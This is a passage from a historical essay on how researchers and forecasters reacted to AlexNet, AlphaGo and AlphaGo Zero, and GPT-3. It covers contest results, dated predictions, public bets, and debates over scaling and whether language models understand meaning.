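| Amsterdam's best entry | 29.6% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| Tokyo's best entry | 26.2% | 24.4% | 18.3% |

Oxford and Amsterdam switched within a year. The Tokyo group, runner-up in 2012, kept its hand-designed features in 2013 and improved by less than two points, then added a convolutional network in 2014. The figure of 16 out of 18 slightly overstates the switch, because at least three of those teams, including Oxford, combined a network with hand-designed features. Hand-designed features were still improving. The best 2013 entry that relied on them alone, from the National University of Singapore, had an error of 22.4%, which would have won easily in 2011 but was twice the 2013 winner's error.

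Object detection moved to neural networks a year later than classification did. The winning detector of 2013, from Amsterdam, still described regions with hand-designed features and used a network only to estimate which objects were likely to be in the image. In 2014, many detection entries built on R-CNN. The delay suggests that researchers were responding to evidence about each task, since researchers who were only following a fashion would probably have switched on both tasks at once.

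Several features of the contest made it possible for sceptics to revise their views quickly. They already accepted the test, and their own methods had set the scores to beat, so they could not easily call it irrelevant after losing. The labels were hidden, which made contamination an unlikely explanation. Luck or small differences in tuning could not explain such a large margin.

Other groups could also run the method themselves, because Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published their code and training took five or six days on two video-game graphics cards. Several 2013 teams built on that code. A Berkeley team entered its own free reimplementation, Decaf. It had an error of 19.2% with a single network, compared with 18.2% for one in the original work, and the team attributed the difference to one training step it had left out. Replications like this one quickly answered Malik's second question,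 whether the result was fragile.

Vision researchers could still use some of their existing expertise after switching to neural networks, which probably also made the switch easier. R-CNN, for example, depended on region proposals, which came from the older tradition. A team could also adopt networks because they won contests, without deciding what it thought about learning in general, so the table is better evidence of a change in practice than of a change in belief.

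### How large the surprise was

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examines whether AlexNet was a sharp break from earlier progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was looking for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet's jump equaled three years when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm, and six by its reciprocal. The last two measures account for the growing difficulty of removing each further percentage point as errors become rare.

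These figures rest on only two years of earlier contests, and AI Impacts acknowledges that such a short record leaves the shape of the trend ambiguous. By these figures, someone who extended the error curve in 2011 would have been a few years too pessimistic about accuracy, but most vision researchers were wrong about which method would produce the gains. That error mattered more for predicting what came next, because AlexNet's builders reported that their results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer, and they expected faster chips and bigger datasets to improve them further.

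### The gelato bet

Once researchers agreed that neural networks worked, they began to debate why. Alexei Efros, a colleague of Malik's at Berkeley, was surprised that training on ImageNet had helped R-CNN so much on PASCAL, because the two datasets use very different labels. He wondered whether the labels mattered at all, or whether the network had benefited from seeing more images.

*"The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!" (almost) 10 Years Later* (Efros, 2023) reproduces the bet that Efros and Malik made about this on 23 September 2014. Malik would buy Efros a gelato if, by 23 September 2015, a method could match or beat R-CNN at PASCAL detection without any extra human annotations. The terms were specific enough that neither man could later reinterpret what he had meant.

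Efros then tried to win. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network on a puzzle that needs no human labels: given two patches from a photograph, work out which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. Learning something about dogs, for example, helps a network place a dog's ear relative to its nose. They then used the network inside R-CNN. On the 2007 version of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN scored 40.7% with no earlier training, 46.3% with the puzzle and 54.2% with ImageNet's labels, according to Hays's 2026 university lecture, *"Unsupervised" Self Supervised Deep Learning*. The puzzle therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between no earlier training and training with ImageNet's labels.

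"Of course, I lost the bet", Efros wrote. He did not argue about the terms, but he still believed that networks could learn to see without labels. Losing did not disprove this, because the bet had only tested whether they could do it within a year. Label-free methods kept improving, and Hays judged that they had come close to matching training with labels, which made the bet "just a bit premature".

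## Go: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, 2015–2017

Convolutional networks, which most vision researchers had adopted by 2014, soon changed computer Go as well. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by the London company Google DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

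### Why Go seemed far off

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives rough sizes for chess and Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 80 moves, which makes about 10<sup>123</sup> possible sequences. A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes about 10<sup>360</sup>.

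Deep Blue had played chess by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reached, but nobody knew how to write a good scoring rule for Go. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a rough score. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not be clear for many moves.

The best programs of the early 2010s got around this with Monte Carlo tree search. They played many quick, partly random games from a position to the end, counted the wins, and simulated more games for the moves that won most often. This brought them to the level of strong amateurs. In July 2014, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto suggested in *Go-bot, Go* that randomness might finally let computers master the game.

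Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional to be "at least a decade away", citing works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Anyone who said this in 2000 or 2002 was right, and Schaeffer and Müller, who wrote those two works, were hopeful by 2014. The third work is a Wired article. Its reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions.

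Two other forecasters, Hiroshi Yamashita and Michael Bowling, came closer by predicting that superhuman Go would arrive much sooner. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, recalled their forecasts in his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. Brundage also publishes dated forecasts of his own and marks them afterwards, as in his later *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018).

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Year implied |
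|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | 2007 | about ten years | 2017 |
| Yamashita, extending the trend in program strength | 2011 | four years | 2015 |
| Coulom | 2014 | "maybe ten years" | 2024 |
| Bowling, who built a champion poker program | 2015 | five years at most | 2020 or earlier |

Coulom probably knew more about Go programs than anyone else in the table, but his prediction was the furthest off. Brundage pointed out that nobody had surveyed experts properly, so the claim that "experts" expected another decade rested on a few selected remarks.

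### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search but guided it with convolutional networks that took in the board as a 19-by-19 image. DeepMind first trained a policy network, which suggested moves, to predict what human experts had played in 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

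The team then made a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it towards moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, they trained a value network to predict who would win from a given position. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised how those games had ended, so they instead used 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

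During a match, AlphaGo ran many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average score of the simulations that have gone through that move, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's score with the result of one fast game played to the finish, and used that average to update Q for every move in the line. When it stopped searching, it played the move it had tried most often.

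If the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.5 and another 0.05, the first move's bonus, u, starts ten times as large as the second's. After AlphaGo has tried the first move 99 times, that bonus has shrunk a hundredfold, to a tenth of the bonus for the untried second move. AlphaGo then tries the second move unless the first has been scoring clearly better. AlphaGo therefore started with the moves humans tended to play but could choose others. It also searched far more selectively than Deep Blue, examining thousands of times fewer positions.

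### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan Hui, the European champion, lost all five formal games to AlphaGo in October 2015, though he won two of five informal games with less time per move. In later comments on one informal game, he said he preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted to the one he had played. He then helped DeepMind prepare for the next match and later co-authored some of its research. On the prediction site Metaculus, the estimated chance that a program would beat a professional rose from 30% to 90%. It went no higher because some users doubted that the match was official enough to count.

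Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles, said before his match that he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1. He had based his forecast on AlphaGo's games against Fan, played five months before the match, and it was reasonable for that version of the program. DeepMind later rated that version at about 3,140 on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Brundage put Lee at around 3,500, so he would have been expected to win nearly nine games in ten against it. But AlphaGo was improving quickly, and the version Lee faced was rated about 3,740.

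The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, which went against established theory. Professionals misread the course of the games as well as this move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recounts in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that high-ranking players who analysed the first two games thought Lee was doing well until the play turned against him. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee had been losing steadily all along. AlphaGo played to maximise its chance of winning, and a half-point win counted as much as a large one, so it gained nothing by building a lead that people could see.

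After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote, "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." He thought people who disagreed with a move by AlphaGo should conclude that they were wrong. AlphaGo then played badly in the fourth game and lost. Yudkowsky left his text up but added a note that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" it. He admitted that he was surprised and called the program "superhuman with bugs". AlphaGo won the match 4–1, which was consistent with another of his forecasts. He had said early in the match that a 3–2 result would surprise him most, because a program was unlikely to be almost exactly as strong as Lee on a date chosen in advance.

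### Brundage's argument about computing power

Brundage published *AlphaGo and AI Progress* at the end of February 2016, after the news of Fan's defeat but before Lee's match. He thought the result was impressive but, given the computing power, data and effort behind it, less sudden than it looked.

His best evidence came from DeepMind's own tests. With one graphics card, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, but with 280 it played like a strong professional. The extra hardware alone raised its rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, enough to win about 99 games in 100 against the weakest version. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, whereas Facebook's rival program, which was improving fast, had one or two. AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs therefore reflected much larger resources as well as a better method.

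Brundage used this explanation to make predictions rather than to dismiss the result. If computing power had improved AlphaGo's play that much, more of it should improve play further. He extended the curve to the thinking time of the coming match and got a rating of about Lee's level. AlphaGo was also getting better in other ways, so he gave it "a very good chance" of winning. Only days before the match, he committed himself publicly to how he would interpret each outcome. He wrote that a win should make people more confident that such methods would improve with scale, and that a loss might mean that some kinds of thinking were harder to achieve this way.

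Brundage's claim that AlphaGo fitted the trend is weaker. Yamashita's trend line came within a year of the right date, but progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage conceded that a forecaster who redrew the line in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later year. Nobody had a formula for how much a large team and budget should add to the trend, so almost any jump could look normal afterwards. Brundage said only that it wasn't obvious whether AlphaGo had departed from a properly adjusted trend.

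How sudden the progress looks also depends on the starting point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* finds that programs took about 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman. Yudkowsky joked that machines had been level with the best humans for "a week in late January". Both can be true, because the gap in skill between a beginner and a champion is much larger than that between champions. People who start paying attention only when a program approaches the top will miss most of its progress.

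### AlphaGo Zero and the objection about human games

A common reservation was that AlphaGo did not rely on learning alone. An AI researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) praised it as "the first clear hybrid" of deep learning with a search method. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that neural networks are not enough by themselves, saw this hybrid design as a limitation and pointed out that the program had also learned from human games. Silver and colleagues had found that the policy network trained only on human moves worked better inside the search than a stronger version trained further through self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

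DeepMind could test the point about human games, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said before the Lee match that it intended to. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules and random moves. It played against itself, using tree search to choose each move, and trained a single network to predict the search's moves and the game's winner. The improved network made the search stronger, and the stronger search produced better games to learn from.

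After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it also had a better network design, so the score alone does not show that human games were unnecessary. DeepMind found that two changes to the design were each worth about 600 Elo points. The team also trained a network of the same design on human moves, which allowed a fairer comparison. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

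The team also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and compared it with the earlier versions. One of these, AlphaGo Master, used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but was also trained on human games and used some hand-designed features.

| Program | Learned from human games | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version that beat Fan | yes | 176 graphics cards | 3,144 |
| Version that beat Lee | yes | 48 of Google's AI chips | 3,739 |
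| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4 AI chips | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | 4 AI chips | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | not given | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), said that systems that learn without human help "perform much better" than those that rely on human expertise. He was right, at least about Go, and anyone who had thought AlphaGo's strength depended on copying people should have dropped the idea.

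Marcus's point about hybrids still held. AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 rating points without search, and its network had learned by imitating the search. But learning now did much of what search had done before, since the network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was nearly as strong as the complete system that had beaten Fan.

AlphaGo Zero also depended on conditions that are rare outside games. Its designers could give it the exact rules, so it could play millions of games and always determine the winner. It needed little hardware to play but a lot to train. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between those two systems.

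### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one project could get far ahead of everyone else through a few deep insights, especially once an AI began to improve itself. They called this scenario "foom". Hanson expected many firms to advance roughly together, because he thought broad ability would require a vast number of separate tools and much accumulated knowledge.

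During the Lee match, Yudkowsky argued that events had matched his account, because one company had overtaken everyone else with one insight, without buying components from the firms that sold Go programs. Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that small teams often make big jumps in a single narrow software product. But artificial general intelligence (AGI), he wrote, would have to be competent at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy, and a nation's abilities grow much more steadily than a firm's. He asked for a dataset of software projects showing that AI progress was unusually uneven.

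AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) emphasised that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got better. He took Hanson to expect that accumulated knowledge of this kind would hold back rapid gains. Hanson could still answer that the real world contains facts much harder to learn than Go, and Yudkowsky suggested writing that assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

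Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools that produced superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. People still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, so finding another was hardly evidence "one way or another" about whether a few would ever be enough. He said the complexity of strong, broad systems would be better evidence, once they existed.

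Hanson was right that a brilliant narrow program was compatible with both his theory and Yudkowsky's, so one example could only be weak evidence for either. But he seems to have given AlphaGo Zero too little weight. It replaced the many hand-made parts of earlier Go programs with a simpler design, and it won. This should have been less likely if architecture matters as little as he had argued. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's side responded better. He said that a long run of systems gaining ability without gaining complexity would move him towards Yudkowsky's view, and that AlphaGo Zero might be the start of such a run but was only one data point.

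Yudkowsky ended his essay by admitting that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He explained that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position, and even further from Hanson's. This is a legitimate update, since a forecaster can be wrong by not going far enough, but it was also convenient because he counted his failed forecast as support for his side of the debate. His theory had centred on self-improving AI. He acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, and concluded that very fast gains could come even without self-improvement.

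### Blind spots in superhuman programs

AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game left it unclear whether its flaw was a bug that developers would soon remove. Yudkowsky expected the answer within a few years, when there would be Go programs as reliable as the best chess engines. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo, a leading, freely available program built along the lines of AlphaGo Zero, still had a serious flaw. They trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings.

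The opponents did not play Go well, but they lured KataGo into positions where it made blunders. The same trick worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and consistently beat these programs without a computer's help. The professionals Yudkowsky had laughed at were often wrong about particular moves, but they were right that a person might be able to spot a real mistake by such a machine.

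A program can therefore beat every champion and still misjudge positions that champions would never create. Its rating measures how well it does against opponents who are trying to play good Go, and it may not meet the positions it handles badly even in millions of games against itself. This supports sceptics who doubted that winning at Go required a general understanding of the game, but their forecasts of when programs would start winning were still wrong, and so was the idea that a program had to copy people to win.

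Defending against such attacks has proved difficult. Wang and colleagues also attacked versions of KataGo that had trained against their method, and found that the core weakness remained.

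## GPT-3 and the argument over scale, 2019–2022

OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, trained the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 only to predict the next piece of a text, and found that they could also answer questions, translate and summarise. Like AlphaGo Zero, the models combined a simple design with a great deal of computing power, but they learned entirely from text that people had written. People disagreed about what the results proved, and above all about how much further the same method could go.

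### What GPT-3 was

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion and learned from 570 gigabytes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes almost the same design as GPT-2's, with one change to how some layers use earlier text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says that participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came "merely" from more parameters and data.

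Both models take in a text, assign a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, pick one, add it to the text and start again. Before GPT-3, researchers usually fine-tuned such a model for a particular task on thousands of labelled examples, much as Malik's team had fine-tuned R-CNN's network. With GPT-3, a user could instead put a few examples in the prompt, without changing any of the model's parameters. If the prompt lists some English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with an untranslated English word, the most probable continuation is that word in French. The paper calls this few-shot learning, or zero-shot when the prompt has only an instruction.

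The results were uneven. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions: detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| HellaSwag: choose the sensible ending | 78.9 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

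The earlier system in both question-answering rows had trained on each kind of question and could search 21 million documents. GPT-3 had to answer from its parameters alone, so its win on TriviaQA was impressive.

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, other researchers had used the LAMBADA benchmark to argue against scale. Doubling the size of a model had raised the best score by only 1.5 points, and they concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 had ten times the parameters of the previous best model and beat its score by 8 points without examples and 18 with them. Some of the extra 10 points came from the format, since the examples showed that the answer had to be a single word. But the smallest model OpenAI trained scored almost 20 points lower with them than without, so only larger models could benefit from the examples.

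Contamination was also possible. OpenAI had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues disclosed this and tried to measure the effect. They found that a significant minority of LAMBADA was in the training text but had made a negligible difference to the score. They left out or marked results on a few other benchmarks where the effect might have been larger.

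### "Just a bigger GPT-2"

Within days, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who liked language models and ran a bot built on GPT-2, published one of the most detailed early criticisms, a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". The blogger argued that GPT-2 had been a fundamental advance because it showed what larger models of this type could do when people didn't know. "Now everyone knows", the blogger wrote, so a still larger model was "the furthest thing from a fundamental advance".

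nostalgebraist also doubted that GPT-3 learned much from the examples in its prompts. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, one example helped, but adding more made little difference. For arithmetic, OpenAI had put 50 solved problems in the prompt. nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could teach a model that the first 49 had not, and guessed that the examples mostly told it which of its existing skills to use. The post was more impressed by an experiment that the paper hardly discussed, in which GPT-3 read the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", and used it correctly in a sentence. It succeeded six times out of six, but OpenAI had not tried it on a larger sample.

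A commenter replied that OpenAI had predicted in its GPT-2 paper that the same design would keep improving with size, and had now confirmed it. This is a good reply, since a successful prediction can be strong evidence for everyone else even if it doesn't surprise the people who made it. Another commenter asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of this size, and nostalgebraist answered steady improvement, with fine-tuned models still well ahead on most tasks. nostalgebraist pointed out that on many individual tests GPT-3's curve had almost flattened by 175 billion parameters, and expected that, as a tool for people, fine-tuning "will always be preferred" to examples in a prompt.

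That forecast was mostly wrong. Most people who use a language model today simply tell it what they want. Developers still fine-tune models, but they now do much of it once, to make a general model follow instructions, so most users don't need a separate model for every task.

### The questions GPT-3 got wrong

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had pointed out AlphaGo's reliance on search, tested GPT-3 that summer with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) presented six failures and linked to a list of everything they had tried.

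In one prompt, somebody with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3's continuation was "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. In a third continuation, a lawyer wore a bathing suit to court. GPT-3 also generated "I have a lot of clothes" in response to a question about where somebody's clothes were after they had been left at the dry cleaner's.

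Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". They argued that the model responded to the juice prompt by writing about death because similar words often come before a death in stories, without working out whether the drink was dangerous. They noted that GPT-2 had failed in the same ways, and wrote that "a hundred times more input data" had helped only a bit. The parameters had grown about a hundredfold, but the text had grown only about fourteenfold, which matters when judging what more data can do.

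Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view its most famous name in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots". Much of their paper was about other problems with large models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in training text too extensive to check. The phrase refers to their claim that a language model stitches together forms of words it has seen, based on how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. They argued that readers supply the meaning they find in the result.

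The claim that language models recombine familiar phrases without meaning anything can be read as a claim about what meaning is or about what models can do. If meaning requires a speaker with something to communicate, then no test score could show that a text predictor has it, just as no evidence could refute Searle's view of Deep Blue. But a system that only recombines familiar phrases should do badly on problems that require more than recombination, and people could test this second claim by giving such problems to the next model.

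### The same questions, two and three years later

In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer OpenAI model nine questions that Gary Marcus had used against GPT-2 and the six from the GPT-3 article. For each of the nine, he also tried a similar question to check that OpenAI had not just patched Marcus's wording. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* put the same fifteen questions to GPT-4 in 2023.

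| Questions | Original model | OpenAI's best in mid-2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that GPT-2 failed | 0 | 5 to 7 | 9 |
| Six that GPT-3 failed | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |

In the model's 2022 answers, the legs were taken off the dining table and the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. The lawyer still went to court in a bathing suit, but the answer added that this would not normally be appropriate, and Alexander gave it half a mark. The model failed on a story about two people buying a present, which Marcus and Davis had taken from a 1972 PhD thesis. They had written in 2020 that the story "remains outside the scope" of AI language technology, but GPT-4 answered it correctly in 2023.

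By 2023 Marcus's questions were famous, and a commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on them. Another tried a couple of variations and found that GPT-4 did just as well. A third pointed out that the articles about the questions printed GPT-3's wrong answers, not the right ones. A model that only recombined this text should have repeated the mistakes. If the articles got into the training data by accident, the parrot theory does not easily explain GPT-4's correct answers. OpenAI could also have added correct answers deliberately, so fresh questions would have been a better test.

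Alexander's title credits the improvement to size, but his test could not show that size was the cause. He called the 2022 model a bigger version of GPT-3, but OpenAI's main known change was further training. People had written example answers and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI had trained it to produce answers that people would rank highly.

The economist Gary Smith noticed the effects of this change and misread them. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, Smith asked GPT-3 in January 2022 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got four contradictory answers. In March the answers were sensible, and answers to some other questions changed overnight. OpenAI had disclosed that it hired about 40 contractors to label data, and Smith concluded that they were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand.

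This was a clear case of explaining away, but people could check the claim. One commenter on the blog asked GPT-3 one of Smith's questions several times in a row and got different answers, because the model picks its words partly at random. OpenAI told a reporter that it did not hire anyone to edit answers. Smith then said he had been mistaken, and the blogger changed the post's title and added a correction. Smith and the blogger handled the correction well, though they could have tested the charge before publishing it by asking GPT-3 the same question ten times.

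### What a prompt can show

In 2020 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a general reason to distrust lists of failures. Branwen wrote in a footnote to the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that generating text from a model "can reveal the presence of knowledge, but not its absence". If GPT-3 solves a problem that it probably couldn't have solved by luck or from memory, it has some ability to solve problems of that kind. If it fails, it may lack that ability, or the prompt may have led it to continue some other kind of text.

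GPT-3's training did not teach it to treat a prompt as an exam question. One of Marcus's prompts for GPT-2 was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and the expected answer was English. The 2022 model completed it with Spanish. Alexander argued that Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English, so Spanish was a reasonable guess at how a real sentence would continue. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

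In a comment on a later post by nostalgebraist (2021), *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a pseudonymous researcher, janus, measured how much a prompt's wording could matter. GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt written like documentation for the programming language Python. Anyone who had tried only the first prompt would have badly underrated the model. The result also supports nostalgebraist's suspicion about few-shot learning, because the best prompt contained no examples.

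Marcus and Davis expected critics to say that a better prompt would fix their examples, and they tried one. They put the cranberry juice story in a long prompt about dangerous and safe mixtures and offered two answers, and GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, so a user cannot rely on the answer. They could have added that a model guessing between two answers would be right half the time. By Bayes' rule, this success can at most double the odds that GPT-3 understood the question.

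People who collect successes can also mislead themselves by trying twenty prompts and showing only the best answer. The statistics blogger who reported Smith's charge made this complaint about Google's chatbot LaMDA. A Google executive had published conversations with LaMDA when outsiders could not try it. If a supporter answers every failure by saying that a better prompt must exist, no failure can refute the claim that the model has the ability.

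The solution is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. Brown and colleagues did this where they could, trying several numbers of examples on a development set before running the best one on the test set. The score measures how well the model does with a well-chosen prompt. This is a fair test of ability, but the score can be much higher than an ordinary user gets.

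### The scaling hypothesis, and who had predicted what

In his essay, Gwern defends what he calls the scaling hypothesis. Its strong form is that intelligence needs no special parts beyond a network design that works at any size. If researchers train ever larger networks of that design on ever more data, he argues, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps with the training task.

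The best evidence was a curve. GPT-3's prediction error, which researchers call its loss, fell almost exactly as an earlier formula implied:

loss = 2.57 × C<sup>−0.048</sup>

C is the amount of computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days (a day of work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second). GPT-3 used about 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 10%, and a thousand times as much as GPT-3 used would lower it to about 1.24.

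These are small gains for huge increases in cost, but Gwern argued that the last small gains require the most understanding. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things", a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" makes a glaring mistake half the time, yet always getting this right would reduce its average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Easy patterns such as spelling account for most of the early improvement. Reducing the error further requires keeping track of who is alive, what a freezer does to ice cream, or where an argument is going.

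Gwern wrote that he had long found this argument unconvincing because it didn't show that a real network would learn such things from a realistic amount of text; the models might have needed more text than exists. He had also thought that the curves were starting to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 passed that point with no visible bend. He wrote of the hypothesis's early advocates, "I have to admit, I was wrong and they were right".

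He was much harsher on other researchers. He wrote that they "have no coherent model of how AI progress happens", that they did not learn from failed predictions, and that their reassurances about AI risk were therefore meaningless. He asked people who were still certain that human-level AI was decades away which specific task and which number would change their minds.

Gwern's question was fair, but his charge is too broad. He based it largely on the tone of public discussion and quoted few dated forecasts from the people he criticised. nostalgebraist did have a model, and had expected much of what the paper reported. The charge also applies to Gwern's own side. He asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear at this size, and answered, "Not that I know of." The formula predicted the loss, but nobody could tell from a loss of 1.73 what the model would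 be able to do. OpenAI's advantage was that it had a precise expectation about one quantity and was willing to spend millions of dollars to test it.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, Gwern describes how the reaction changed. At first, most people who noticed the GPT-3 paper found it disappointing. Half a year later it had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected the result. By 2022 they found it boring, because they thought it obvious that a larger model would do better. If this account is accurate, it is a clear example of absorption. But Gwern names nobody, and some of those who were bored in 2022 may have already believed in scale in 2020.

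### A bet about ravens and llamas

Alexander reran Marcus's questions as part of an argument about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes images from written descriptions. DALL-E 2 often mixed up the parts of a scene, for example by giving one character's hat to another. Alexander expected "a few months of future research" to fix most such problems. A reader called Vitor disagreed and offered to bet. Vitor thought the system made these mistakes because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that fixing them might take human-level AI.

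They agreed on five descriptions, including a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth, and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. The best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if at least three of the five descriptions produced at least one picture that was right in every detail.

These terms favoured Alexander more than they may seem to. If attempts are independent, a generator that gets only one picture in ten right has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of getting at least one right in ten attempts, and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of five descriptions. The bet could therefore show that a system could compose such scenes, but not that it did so reliably.

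In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. The pictures showed robots instead of people because Google did not let the system draw people. Many readers thought the pictures got details wrong, and workers at a data-labelling company who judged them agreed. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In 2025 he declared victory again with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got the scenes right.

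Vitor was wrong that the problem would outlast the three years, unless GPT-4o counts as human-level AI, which few people would say. Alexander's estimate of a "few months" was also wrong, and he had been too quick to accept flawed pictures as proof. The result only partly supported the explanation based on size. Alexander had guessed that a better language model would fix the problem, and GPT-4o did draw its pictures with the same network that handled language. But it used a different method from DALL-E 2, so it was not just a larger version of the same system.

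### Which objections lasted

In 2022, Marcus responded to Alexander by offering his own bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. They disagreed about whether a better model would always lack something essential, and Alexander argued that a list of current failures cannot settle this. He had asked a five-year-old the same questions as GPT-3. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%, but a five-year-old's mistakes don't show that the child will never reason.

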